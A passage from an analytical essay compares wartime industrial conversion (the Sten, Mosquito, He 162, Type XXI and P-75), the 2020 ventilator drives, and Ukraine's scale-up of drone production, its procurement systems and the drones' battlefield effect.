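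The official history concludes that converting a plant usually took less time than building one. Its averages suggest that the saving was often small, and far less than the 14 to 18 months estimated earlier from modern figures. One reason is that wartime America built factories quickly. The average new assembly plant had produced an acceptable plane in less time than a modern Western factory takes to build. The other reason is that switching a car plant to aircraft engines is a bigger change than switching between car models, which is what the modern conversion figure is based on. Conversion could save more time today than it did then if new factories remain slow to build and the weapon needs little special machinery.

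Reuther was right about how slow the new plants would be. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Older plants, many of them enlarged with British and French money, had to supply the aircraft for the first year of the war. But if the car engine plants had started converting in January 1941 and taken the average time, they would have reached full production around the end of 1942, well over a year later than Reuther promised.

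The delay in deciding to convert probably hurt production more than the choice between old plants and new ones did. In 1941 the car industry's munitions were worth only a quarter as much as its cars and trucks, and most of those munitions were vehicles. By June 1942 the industry held $15 billion of war orders. The War Department had tried to plan for conversion earlier. Its officers had surveyed some 20,000 factories and set aside about half of them for particular munitions, but they had no authority to place matching orders. By the time Congress let the services negotiate contracts, in July 1940, most of those plans were out of date.

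The department had more faith in "educational orders", small peacetime contracts that paid a company to make a few of an unfamiliar weapon and so discover the problems of tooling. It asked for them from 1927, but Congress did not agree until 1938. Aircraft makers then opposed giving any to carmakers. Ford, Chrysler and Hudson received $11 million of these orders in 1941, when they were already preparing to make bombers. A government that wants a reserve of civilian factories today could pay for trial production instead of keeping a list of plants. Trial orders would save the most time if they also paid for the special machinery in advance, since the engine plants spent so long waiting for theirs.

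## Weapons and ventilators redesigned for civilian workshops

Detroit's engine plants took almost two years to reach full production because aircraft engines needed special machines that car plants lacked. A designer can shorten that wait by choosing a product that civilian firms can make with the machines and skills they already have. Several governments tried this during the Second World War, and Britain and the United States tried it again in 2020, when they feared running out of ventilators. The results range from a gun that Britain made by the million to a General Motors fighter that the US Army Air Forces cancelled after fourteen aircraft.

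### Submachine guns of pressed steel

The British army lost a great many weapons when it evacuated Dunkirk in 1940, while it was also expanding. It bought all the American Thompson submachine guns it could get, but there were too few, and each cost $200 in 1939 and still $70 in 1942. Two government designers, Reginald Shepherd and Harold Turpin, developed the Sten, which cost about $11. Turpin built the first one by hand in 36 days, finishing in January 1941, and the gun entered service later that year.

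Most of the Sten was stamped steel with a little welding. Some versions had only 47 parts, two of which needed machining. Small workshops that had never made a gun could therefore produce many of the parts and leave the assembly to the government's factory at Enfield. The toy company Lines Brothers became the largest producer of the simplest version, the Mark III, which took five hours of labour. At that rate, all 876,886 Mark IIIs would have taken about 4.4 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 2,000 people. Total production of all versions was around four million.

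British gunmakers meanwhile made about 81,000 Lanchesters, submachine guns with a similar layout but pre-war materials and finish. Most went to the Royal Navy, which needed far fewer guns than the army, so manufacturing methods explain only part of the difference in output.

The Sten had an effective range of about 60 metres, compared with 500 for the army's standard rifle. It jammed when dirt got into the magazine, and it could fire if a soldier dropped it. Quality varied between makers. The army accepted these faults because it needed automatic weapons at once, and a soldier could usually clear a jam on the spot.

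Britain also reached a limit in simplifying the gun. The Mark III had 48 parts, compared with 69 in the Mark II, but soldiers could not replace its barrel, so a damaged barrel meant scrapping the whole gun. It also failed more often than the Mark II, and Britain stopped making it in September 1943. Once the danger of invasion had passed, Britain produced the Mark V, which was better made and had a wooden stock.

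In October 1942, the US Army settled its requirements for a gun like the Sten, to be made of sheet metal throughout with as little machining as possible. George Hyde of General Motors' Inland division designed the gun, and Inland's chief engineer organised the tooling. The Army approved it as the M3 in December and gave production to Guide Lamp, a GM division in Anderson, Indiana, that already knew how to shape thin metal in quantity from making car headlamps. Guide Lamp made 606,694 M3s by 1945, at about $20 each.

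The M3 took about two months to design but did not reach combat until the summer of 1944, a year and a half after its approval. Production delays and requests for changes held it up, and the Army had to keep buying Thompsons until February 1944. That month, units training in the United States began reporting that the M3's cocking mechanism was breaking. The Army had meant soldiers to throw away a broken M3, so it had supplied no spare parts. When design changes led to a shortage of guns, Army workshops had to make the parts.

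Testing had revealed a different fault before production began. A prototype fired more than 5,000 rounds with only two failures to feed, but all four Army boards that tried the gun reported trouble with the magazine. The gun's designers had modelled it on the Sten's magazine, which came from an older German gun and had the same weakness. The Army did not change the magazine, and soldiers complained about it for as long as the M3 was in service. Starting from a proven design saves time, but its faults carry over to the new weapon unless someone fixes them.

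### Two wooden aircraft

In July 1938 the aircraft maker Geoffrey de Havilland told the British Air Ministry that a war would make aluminium and steel scarce, while wood would remain available. His company had already built a wooden airliner, the Albatross. A wooden warplane could also employ furniture makers, whose workshops and skills were of little use for metal aircraft. The resulting plane was the Mosquito, and furniture firms in London and High Wycombe made large parts of it.

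The Mosquito depended on a change in requirements as well as materials. The ministry wanted a bomber with gun turrets and at least three crew. De Havilland proposed one with a crew of two that would be fast enough to do without guns. Air Marshal Wilfrid Freeman, responsible for the air force's research and development, got the requirement for defensive weapons dropped. Leaving out the turrets made the aircraft faster and simpler to build. In 1941 it was among the fastest operational aircraft in the world, so a weapon designed for civilian workshops is not always worse.

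The first order of 50 Mosquitos took about 29 months from the start of design to final delivery, which was not especially quick. The design team started work in October 1939, and the ministry ordered the aircraft the following March. After Dunkirk the government paused the project to concentrate on five existing types. The prototype flew in November 1940, and the Mosquito entered service a year later. De Havilland had promised all 50 by the end of 1941 but had built only 20 by then. It delivered the rest by mid-March 1942. Production eventually reached 7,781, including some built after the war.

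Furniture makers could not make the engines. Each Mosquito needed two Rolls-Royce Merlins, which Spitfires and Hurricanes also used. Gliders had no engines, so they avoided this bottleneck. In the United States, the piano maker Steinway and the guitar maker Gibson turned to making glider parts, according to Manufacturing Business Technology.

Wooden construction also made the aircraft depend on sound glue joints. In 1944 several Mosquitoes broke up in the air in India. Officials first suspected the climate, but investigators then found badly glued joints in aircraft that had never been to the tropics and traced the fault to de Havilland's plants.

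Germany also used wood, but in a much greater hurry. On September 8, 1944, its air ministry asked for a cheap jet fighter that semi-skilled and unskilled workers, including slave labourers, could assemble. Companies had ten days to submit designs, and mass production was to begin by January 1. Heinkel won with the He 162, helped by a year of earlier work on light jets. The plane used an existing engine and landing-gear parts from another fighter, and it first flew on December 6, 89 days after the request.

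The glue failed on that first flight. British bombers had destroyed the factory that made the usual adhesive for aircraft plywood, and the replacement was so acidic that it damaged the wood. On the second flight, four days later, part of the wing came off and the test pilot died. Engineers found that the wing needed strengthening, but they had no time to wait for a new one, so they continued testing at lower speeds. The plane then proved unstable, and again they could make only small changes. The loss of the glue factory also hurt other German aircraft, including the Focke-Wulf Ta 154, a wooden night fighter nicknamed the Moskito, of which Germany built only 28.

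Germany had nearly 1,000 He 162s on its assembly lines when the war ended but had delivered only about 120. Most of those never flew, for lack of parts, fuel or pilots. Even a perfect aircraft would have met the same shortages, so the He 162's crashes are better evidence about its design than its tiny effect on the war. Eric Brown, a British test pilot who flew one after the war, thought it could have been a "first-rate" fighter in experienced hands but was unsuitable for beginners, though some officials had wanted to give it to student pilots.

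The Mosquito and the He 162 both used wood, existing engines and ideas from earlier projects. The Mosquito entered service a year after its first flight, while deliveries of the He 162 began within weeks of its first flight. Bad glue killed people in both aircraft, but the British had thousands of sound Mosquitoes by the time they discovered the problem.

### A submarine built by inland steel firms

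The Type XXI was a German submarine with a streamlined hull and about three times the usual number of batteries, which let it travel much faster and farther underwater than earlier types. According to HistoryNet, Admiral Karl Dönitz's construction staff wanted in 1943 to build two prototypes, which would take at least 18 months, and then spend about as long correcting them. On that schedule, the submarine would not have been ready for battle before the end of 1946. Dönitz asked the armaments minister, Albert Speer, for a faster plan, and Speer's ministry proposed skipping the prototypes.

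Speer gave the job to Otto Merker, a manager who had made trucks and fire engines. Merker divided the submarine into eight sections, as American shipbuilders had done with simple cargo ships. According to NavWeaps, about 32 shipyards and structural engineering firms built the bare sections, about 16 others installed the engines, pipes and wiring, and three shipyards welded the finished sections together. Many of the steel firms were far inland and sent their sections to the coast by barge.

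A submarine's hull has to withstand enormous pressure, so it can't tolerate the rough joints that a cargo ship can. Few of the steel firms had built ships, and shipyard workers found gaps of up to three centimetres between sections that should have fitted exactly. Some welds were bad enough to be fatal in a deep dive. Trials then exposed faults in the steering, the snorkel, the engines and the torpedo-loading gear. According to HistoryNet, a Type XXI took 180 days to build and, on average, another 120 to repair.

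NavWeaps gives a far more favourable account of the method, listing construction at seven weeks, against 27 for the Type IX, an older submarine of similar size. The seven weeks probably cover only the last stage, in the shipyard, because Merker's schedule allowed four months for building the sections and two more for assembling them. If so, the method freed the shipyards sooner, which mattered because they were the scarce resource. But 180 days of building and 120 of repairs add up to about 43 weeks, so each Type XXI took much longer to become usable than a Type IX took to build.

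Inexperienced factories were only one cause. U-boat Archive's *Former German Submarine Type XXI* (1946), a US Navy assessment, found that the Germans started construction before they had fully thought out the design. A companion report on the hull, Portsmouth Naval Shipyard's *Former German Submarine Type XXII* (1946), whose title gets the number wrong, describes a test in which the lower part of the hull failed at less than its intended pressure. German engineers blamed the way the design joined the frames. A prototype might have revealed this flaw, which even perfect workmanship would not have fixed. Allied bombing also disrupted the supply of sections, engines and steel.

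Germany commissioned about 120 Type XXIs, though NavWeaps counts 145 delivered. Only one began a war patrol, on April 30, 1945, and it sank nothing before the ceasefire. That was still some 20 months earlier than the cautious plan would have allowed. *Innovation for Its Own Sake* (Jones, 2014) argues that the programme looks more rational than its reputation suggests, given the priorities behind it. For a navy that expected to lose without a new submarine, skipping the prototypes was a reasonable gamble. Ordering more than a hundred before testing one was harder to justify, since every boat then needed the same repairs.

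### A fighter made from parts of other aircraft

General Motors tried to save design time by reusing parts. Its designer, Donald Berlin, had created the P-40 fighter before joining the company. He proposed the P-75, a plane with the P-40's wings, the A-24 dive bomber's tail and the P-47's landing gear, according to the University of Houston's *The XP-75*. Berlin claimed that car-industry methods could turn out several hundred fighters a day, according to Kaiserslautern American's *Aircraft, awful and awesome*. The Army Air Forces ordered two prototypes in October 1942.

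The plane first flew in November 1943. In tests, it handled poorly in a spin, its engine overheated and gave less power than planned, and its centre of mass turned out to have been miscalculated. These faults show why an aircraft built from proven parts can still perform badly. A wing works well with a certain weight, engine and tail, and the P-75 changed all of them. Its 24-cylinder engine was also new to fighters, and was mounted behind the pilot and connected to the propellers by a long shaft.

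The Army Air Forces had been confident enough to prepare for mass production of the P-75 before the plane had proved itself. By the time it cancelled the programme in 1944, it had spent more than $9 million and received fourteen aircraft. Flying's *The Unconventional Fisher P-75 Eagle* attributes the cancellation to persistent technical problems. According to *Fisher P-75 Eagle*, redesign had corrected most of the faults by September 1944, but the Army Air Forces had by then decided to limit the number of aircraft types it used. On either account, the borrowed parts saved too little time. The plane's intended role had also changed during development, from intercepting enemy aircraft to escorting bombers over long distances.

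The P-75 was a weak test of designing aircraft for a car plant. Its parts came from other military aircraft, so a carmaker's presses and engine lines were no better suited to it than to any other fighter.

### The ventilator drives of 2020

A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. In March 2020 governments expected Covid-19 to fill hospitals with such patients, and specialist manufacturers could not increase output fast enough. Ventilators are like hard-to-make weapons in that they have hundreds of parts, a fault can kill, and a regulator has to approve them, but they involve no explosives or military secrets.

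General Motors worked with Ventec, a small company near Seattle that already sold a machine combining a ventilator with four other devices, including an oxygen concentrator and a suction pump. Together they produced a simpler version that left out most of the other devices. GM found suppliers for the parts and set up assembly at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The first machines reached hospitals in mid-April, about a month after the companies began working together. By the start of September they had delivered all 30,000 machines the government had ordered, for $489 million, or about $16,300 each.

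Ford and GE Healthcare licensed an even simpler product, a ventilator from Airon, a small Florida company that was making three a day. The ventilator runs on the pressure of the gas supply and needs no electricity, so it has fewer parts that could run short. Ford built it at a components plant in Michigan under a $336 million contract for 50,000, or about $6,700 each. Ford had aimed to finish in early July but took until about the end of August.

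Ford thus made two-thirds more machines than GM in about the same time, at less than half the price. But intensive-care specialists warned that the Airon model was too basic for many of the sickest Covid patients, who can need weeks of finely adjusted ventilation. It was more useful for moving patients or treating milder cases. Ford's programme would be the better one if judged only by the number of units made. Judging cheap missiles by number alone can be misleading in the same way, because they may destroy few targets.

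In both cases the partners began with a machine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared. In March 2020 the FDA let manufacturers change parts, materials and production sites without first submitting a new application. This spared them much of the wait for clearance, but they still had to test each machine.

Britain tried existing and new ventilator designs side by side. On March 16, 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked manufacturers for help, and within days the medical regulator published a minimum specification for a ventilator that industry could make quickly. The first version described a machine that could keep a patient stable for a few hours. The regulator raised the standard in April, after doctors learned that Covid patients needed longer and more complicated treatment.

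A consortium that included Airbus, Ford, Rolls-Royce and several Formula One teams concentrated on ventilators from two established British companies, Smiths and Penlon. Smiths already had an approved portable model. Penlon adapted its ventilator from its anaesthetic machines, and the regulator approved it on April 16, a month after Johnson's appeal. Before then, the two companies together could make 50 to 60 ventilators a week. The consortium made more than 400 a day on its best days and had made 13,437 by early July, including 11,683 of Penlon's.

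The new designs fared worse. Engineers from the Red Bull and Renault racing teams helped develop a simple ventilator called BlueSky, but the government dropped it in mid-April because it no longer suited the patients. Dyson, which makes vacuum cleaners, designed a ventilator from scratch and received a provisional order for 10,000. In late April Dyson announced that the country did not need them, after the company had spent about £20 million of its own money.

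Falling demand helped to end Dyson's project, so its machine may have worked. The comparison shows that adapted designs were quicker, but not whether the new ones would have been any good. Speed mattered most, however, because even the successful programmes delivered most of their machines after the first peak. The number of British patients on ventilators peaked at about 3,300 in mid-April, before most of the consortium's output arrived.

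### Where redesign worked

| Product | Starting point | Testing before quantity production | Likely result of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sten | Features of an existing gun | Brief | A jam, occasionally an accidental shot |
| M3 | The Sten's approach | About two months | A jam or a broken handle |
| Mosquito | Wooden airliner and a proven engine | About a year of flying before service | Loss of the aircraft |
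| He 162 | Earlier studies and an existing engine | A few weeks of flying | Loss of the aircraft |
| Type XXI | New hull with conventional engines | No prototype | Loss of the submarine |
| P-75 | Parts from several aircraft, with a new layout | Tooling began before the tests were complete | Loss of the aircraft |
| GM, Ford and Penlon ventilators | Machines already in medical use | Weeks, on top of their earlier record | Death of a patient |

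The two guns did a simple job and were still useful with some faults, so their makers could start production early and fix problems as they went. The same reasoning applies to cheap drones and cruise missiles, but not to submarines, where even one bad weld in a hundred is unacceptable.

A design did not have to be simple to succeed, though. The Mosquito was a demanding aircraft and the ventilators had to keep people alive, yet both succeeded. In each case the designers knew the basic technology well and changed only some of it. De Havilland had built fast wooden aircraft before, and Penlon knew how its ventilator behaved in an operating theatre. The companies had already learned from long use some of what they would otherwise have had to learn from testing, so they could move quickly without taking the risks that Heinkel took.

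In each failure, the builders committed to mass-producing a new machine with little tolerance for error before they knew whether it worked. Prefabrication had worked for cargo ships, plywood for the Mosquito and the P-40's wing for the P-40, but problems appeared when they were combined with something new, such as a pressure hull, a different glue or a heavier plane.

Civilian makers also did best when the product required work they already did. Guide Lamp shaped thin metal, furniture makers joined wood, and GM's electronics plant assembled small devices with wiring and circuit boards. The inland steel firms could cut and weld plate but had never needed the accuracy that building submarines requires.

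These cases are too few and too famous to yield a success rate. Historians and advocates remember the Sten because it worked, and the Type XXI and the He 162 because they were spectacular. Ordinary failures, such as a simplified weapon that a test board rejected or a workshop whose parts never passed inspection, leave far fewer records. Two of the three wartime failures also come from Germany in the last two years of the war, when bombing and shortages would have damaged almost any programme, while Britain had more time to correct its mistakes.

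The British ventilator effort is a fairer sample, because the government chose its designs before anyone knew which would succeed. The consortium made thousands of ventilators from designs that two medical manufacturers already understood, while the well-known attempts at new designs produced none for hospitals during the first wave.

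## Ukraine's drone production and what it achieved in battle

Britain and its allies made about four million Stens in the Second World War, and Ukraine may make twice as many FPV drones in 2026 alone. An FPV drone suits civilian makers even better than the Sten did, because hobbyists were already building similar machines from motors, cameras, radios and batteries that anyone could order online. Volunteers and soldiers began turning them into weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Companies, few of which converted an existing factory, then took over most of the work, and the state became their main customer.

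### From volunteers to millions a year

Ukrainian production figures often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Capacity is what makers could build if somebody paid for it, orders are what the government has contracted to buy, output is what leaves the workshops, and deliveries are what reaches the armed forces. Some totals cover only FPVs, while others include reconnaissance drones, bombers, interceptors and ground robots.

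Numbers for the first two years are patchy. The industry was still small in 2022, when it made a net loss of more than 2 billion hryvnias (about $46 million), according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The best guide to the scale of the fighting in 2023 is an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, as Forces News reported. Many of those were imported camera drones, so the estimate doesn't show how many Ukraine made.

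At the end of 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a plan to make about a million drones. State contracts for 2024 covered 1.6 million drones of all types, though about 367,000 had not arrived when the defence ministry gave the figure (Bukvy, *State contracts must get Ukrainian army 1.6 million drones*). The ministry expected to receive three million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times the 2024 number (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). That implies about 1.2 million FPV drones in 2024, so Ukraine reached Zelensky's target in roughly a year.

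Zelensky said in June 2025 that Ukraine could produce about eight million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money, according to the defence publisher Janes. Actual output in 2025 was a little over four million drones, according to ministry figures in Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026), so about half of the claimed capacity went unused. Zelensky had a reason to overstate capacity, because he was asking NATO governments and companies to invest. In October 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, raised the claim to 20 million for 2026 if partners helped to pay, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine plans to build 20 million drones in 2026*.

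The government's plan for 2026 was just over seven million drones. By July, Zelensky put output at ten million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The latest estimate comes from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, who told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that Ukraine would make eight to nine million FPVs this year, not counting other types (РБК-Україна, late November 2026, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). His estimate is unofficial and well above the six to seven million that *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gave in July, but it is consistent with Zelensky's total.

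Official figures for 2026 deliveries are harder to use. In October, the state's Defence Procurement Agency reported that its FPV orders were already 54 percent above those for all of 2025 and that FPV deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold, according to РБК-Україна's *Тактичні ракети, літаки та 5 000 пікапів* (2026). The agency did not make clear which period of 2025 it was comparing deliveries with, so the increase can't be converted into a number of drones. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, misstates this rise of almost 270 percent in deliveries as a 370 percent rise in production.

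| Year | Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Losses | About 10,000 a month, all types | Forces News |
| 2024 | State orders | 1.6 million, all types | Bukvy |
| 2024 | Deliveries | About 1.2 million FPVs | Calculated from Zadorozhnyy |
| 2025 | Capacity | About 8 million, all types | Janes |
| 2025 | Output | More than 4 million, all types | Wall |
| 2025 | Deliveries | 3 million FPVs | Zadorozhnyy |
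| 2026 | Capacity | 20 million, with foreign money | Novyny.LIVE |
| 2026 | Output | 10 million a year, all types | Struck-Feshchenko |
| 2026 | Output | 8 to 9 million FPVs | РБК-Україна |

The totals are very large, but the growth rate is less unusual. FPV deliveries grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, and total drone output grew about as much in 2026. American fighter production in the Second World War grew 2.8-fold a year on Denain and Rivière's figures, although a fighter is far more complicated and most of the plants were new. Limited money is the most likely reason drone output did not grow faster, since output rose as orders did. In the first half of 2026 the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (nearly $8 billion), twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed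 for the military* (2026).

### What Ukraine repurposed

Ukraine's drone production drew mainly on the supply chain for hobby drones. People who race drones or film with them had already created a world market for the parts, including flight controllers, the small computers that keep a drone steady. The parts were cheap and largely interchangeable, and many came from China.

Drone assembly took little new capital. A company could rent a workshop and train people from other trades, so it avoided the waits for buildings and special machines that had delayed Detroit.

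The people who make Ukraine's drones came from a wide range of jobs. Fire Point, which makes the long-range FP-1 drone, began as a casting agency for films. Wild Hornets began as a group of volunteers building FPV drones with donated money, and later developed the Sting, a drone that intercepts other drones. Charities still pay for some of the equipment. The Prytula Foundation, one of the largest, has bought interceptors that it says cost less than $2,000 each.

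Some civilian products needed no redesign. The ministry's list of drones that front-line units should receive every month includes the Mavic, a Chinese camera drone sold to consumers. The procurement agency has also been buying 5,000 pickup trucks, in what it calls the largest competitive vehicle purchase in the history of Ukrainian state procurement. Carmakers can supply those trucks from their ordinary production lines.

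Prices for FPV drones vary more than the phrase "$400 drone" suggests. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives that price for a drone whose maker had also won a German-financed order for 50,000 drones. *Более миллиона дронов получили военные за год из-за DOT-Chain Defence* (2026), from Ukraine's Центр журналистских расследований (Centre for Investigative Journalism), reports that the order was for a model called the Shrike and was worth €90 million, or €1,800 per drone. The more expensive drones may have better cameras or radios, and the contract may include control equipment and spares. A planner who budgeted for millions of drones at $400 each could run out of money well before buying them all.

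A hobby supplier can provide every part of an FPV drone except the explosive, which has to come from the arms industry. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPVs in 2026 and 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types.

Established factories abroad are starting to join in. Britain is to make Ukrainian-designed interceptors, and Germany is to help mass-produce Ukrainian drones on automated lines. But Euromaidan Press reports that a commander in Ukraine's drone forces told the news outlet NV he expected most of the 2026 increase to come from inside the country. Larger industrial firms have thus joined after the workshops had settled on designs and proved that they worked.

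### Letting units choose

A weapon that changes this often would be hard to buy through ordinary military procurement, in which an office writes a specification and a contractor meets it years later. Ukraine's alternative is an online marketplace called DOT-Chain Defence. A combat unit gets a budget and orders what it wants from a catalogue, without a paper request or approval from its superiors. The procurement agency handles the contract, payment and transport.

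The marketplace opened in July 2025 as a trial for 12 brigades, with a few dozen FPV models. By October 2026 more than 500 units were using it to choose from about 1,300 products by almost 300 Ukrainian manufacturers. Goods in stock arrived in eight days on average. The marketplace had by then delivered more than 1.4 million items, including jammers, ammunition and ground robots as well as drones, for over 95 billion hryvnias, or about $1,600 each. The average was closer to $1,300 in August, so units seem to have been shifting to more expensive equipment.

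Arsen Zhumadilov, who ran the agency until this autumn, said in August that manufacturers regularly chosen by military units had multiplied their capacity within six months. He was describing his own project, but the mechanism is plausible, because a small firm with repeat orders can rent more space and buy more parts with less risk than one waiting for a single large contract.

A second system gives more drones and other equipment to units that use drones well. Soldiers upload video of each hit to Delta, the armed forces' digital battle-management system, and staff at Brave1, a government body for defence technology, verify it. The unit earns points, which it can exchange for the equipment (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*).

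Since March 2026 the ministry has also used these records for its own direct purchases. Staff rank drones by combat performance, the General Staff picks from the ranking based on what units have requested, and the agency signs the contracts. Conventional programmes qualify a weapon before its first combat use. Ukraine does much of this testing continuously at the front, and a drone that stops being effective drops down the ranking and loses orders. Ukraine can afford this because a failed FPV wastes only a few hundred dollars.

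New products in Ukraine still have to go through codification, the formal step that admits them to military supply. The agency can sign a contract during codification, but it makes the advance payment only once the product is codified. In October, the agency could not yet buy several products because it was still waiting for approved technical specifications.

However, the points reward what a camera can record, so a drone that blocks a road for a week may earn less than one that hits a single soldier. Rankings based on past hits can also favour an established model over a new one that few units have tried. Russia evidently thinks the marketplace works, since it has set up a copy called Roi.Market, where volunteers, foundations and other sponsors can pay for the orders.

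### Russia's plant at Yelabuga

Russia, by contrast, built dedicated production halls in the Alabuga special economic zone, near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, to make versions of Iran's Shahed one-way attack drone. The zone can now produce more than 3,000 petrol-engined Shaheds and over 3,500 of the newer jet-powered types a month, according to BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі понад 3000 бензинових*. The UK government (2026) estimated that Russia launched about 6,500 one-way attack drones in March, about as many as this one site can make in a month.

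Russia is still expanding its drone production. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reported five new halls in September and noted that the drones use Chinese parts. Another expansion covers more than 1,000 hectares (NV, *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show*, 2026). Concentrating so much production in one place makes it a target for Ukrainian strikes, so Russia is building about 42,000 square metres of workshops underground (NV, *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga*, 2026). Ukraine's scattered workshops need less of this protection, because no single strike can stop much of the output.

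Materials may limit Russia's next increase. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked papers from the state nuclear company Rosatom about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. According to the papers, the plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 percent. These figures imply current output of about 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month, which matches the figure for petrol-engined Shaheds. But the increase would take until 2029, and supporters of conversion hope to avoid that kind of delay.

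Ukraine has built up its own production of long-range drones without relying on a single giant plant. It was making about 300 a day in August and wanted to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The August rate comes to about 9,000 a month, more than the capacity reported for Yelabuga, though the two totals may cover drones of quite different sizes. Both new plants and dispersed workshops can evidently make thousands of drones a month. The choice between them probably depends less on speed than on the threat of air attack and how much control a government wants.

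Russia also makes small drones in large numbers. It plans to build 7.3 million FPVs in 2026, about three million more than it made last year. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Russian forces have used FPVs systematically since early 2025 against roads and supply lines behind the Ukrainian front. If both sides can buy from the same civilian suppliers, starting early gives a country at most a temporary lead.

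### What the drones did at the front

Ukrainian estimates of what drones contribute range from 70 to 95 percent because some count strikes, some count targets hit and some count casualties. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said drones carried out 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites Ukrainian estimates that drones contribute to up to 80 percent of Russian targets hit, which can include targets that a drone finds and a gun destroys. In its September 2026 casualty figures, the defence ministry attributes to drones 71 percent of Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded (32,739 of 46,230).

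The 71 percent figure is more reliable than the other two, but it divides a count by an estimate. Brave1 checks video of each drone hit, but nobody films every shell burst, so the total for all weapons is much less certain. Ukraine also has an incentive to report high enemy losses, and its units earn points for each one. Still, independent journalists and Russian behaviour both support the general picture. Drones have made tanks rare within about 20 kilometres of the front. Firsov says that Russian infantry once attacked in groups of 30 to 50 and now attack in groups of two to four.

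Russian casualties from drones have not risen in proportion to the number of drones this year. The ministry's monthly counts, listed in h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026), varied between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September and peaked in March. Zhumadilov says leading manufacturers were multiplying their capacity during this period. Russian soldiers may have spread out and hidden, leaving pilots fewer targets for each extra drone. Units may also have turned more of their drones against vehicles, guns and supply routes, or had trouble training enough pilots. In each case, drone production would no longer be what limits casualties.

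At the average monthly rate, drones would kill or severely wound about 365,000 Russian soldiers in 2026. If Ukraine makes eight to nine million FPVs that year, that is 22 to 25 FPVs per casualty. This ratio is a rough measure of effort rather than a hit rate, because many FPVs attack equipment, some remain in store, and other kinds of drone cause some of the casualties. It does show why a $400 drone destroying a $19 million helicopter is a poor guide to average returns, since that comparison leaves out the drones that missed or never found anything worth hitting.

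### Jamming, optical fibre and fog

Many drones fail because the enemy jams their radio link. RUSI's researchers found in 2023 that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for about every 10 kilometres of front, mostly aimed at drones. Drone makers responded by changing frequencies and radios, which they could do quickly because they bought interchangeable parts and had little dedicated tooling to alter.

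A more radical answer was to do without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag. But it is another civilian part, an ordinary telecommunications product, so protecting a drone from jamming doesn't always require special military components.

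However, a country that relies on commercial parts has to compete for them with other buyers, including its enemy, and this can also cause shortages. World prices for optical fibre rose so quickly that Ukraine's government had to let manufacturers adjust the value of contracts they had already signed. Otherwise, small firms with fixed-price contracts might have stopped deliveries or gone bankrupt.

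Fibre-optic cables do not help drones cope with bad weather. On November 13, 2026, Russian troops attacked under fog towards the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 Russian soldiers hit that day, down more than a third from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. Artillery crews can keep firing in fog if they already know where to aim.

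### The sceptics' case

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, warns Western armies against building their forces around drones. He told Forces News that drones "are not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems". He thinks they help those systems get through to their targets. Ukraine relied on small drones partly because it was short of shells and aircraft and was defending a slow-moving front that pilots could reach from nearby shelters. A weapon with a range of 20 kilometres would be of little use to forces separated by hundreds of kilometres of sea.

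RUSI's evidence on long-range drones is more damaging to the case for cheap weapons. When Ukraine attacks well-defended targets, it sends 100 to 150 drones costing $20,000 to $80,000 each, and about ten get through, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Their small warheads often do damage that Russia can quickly repair. These drone numbers and prices are real, unlike the invented ones used earlier for LUCAS. Defences, faults and jamming stop 90 to 93 percent of the drones, so Ukraine spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrives. The upper figure is close to the price of an American JASSM-ER cruise missile, which carries a far larger warhead, although defenders would stop some of those as well.

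The best reply is Plichta's *Precise mass in action*, which studied Ukraine's one-way attack drones from June 2022 to January 2025 and found that they did Russia severe harm even though air defences could shoot them down. RUSI itself accepts that a small warhead can cause much greater damage at some facilities. Ukrainian drones can now fly more than 2,000 kilometres, so Russia has to defend thousands of possible targets, and every air defence unit that guards a refinery is unavailable at the front.

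The two findings are compatible. Cheap long-range drones work best against targets that are fragile, numerous and hard to defend, so civilian production is more useful against an enemy with a large, exposed economy.

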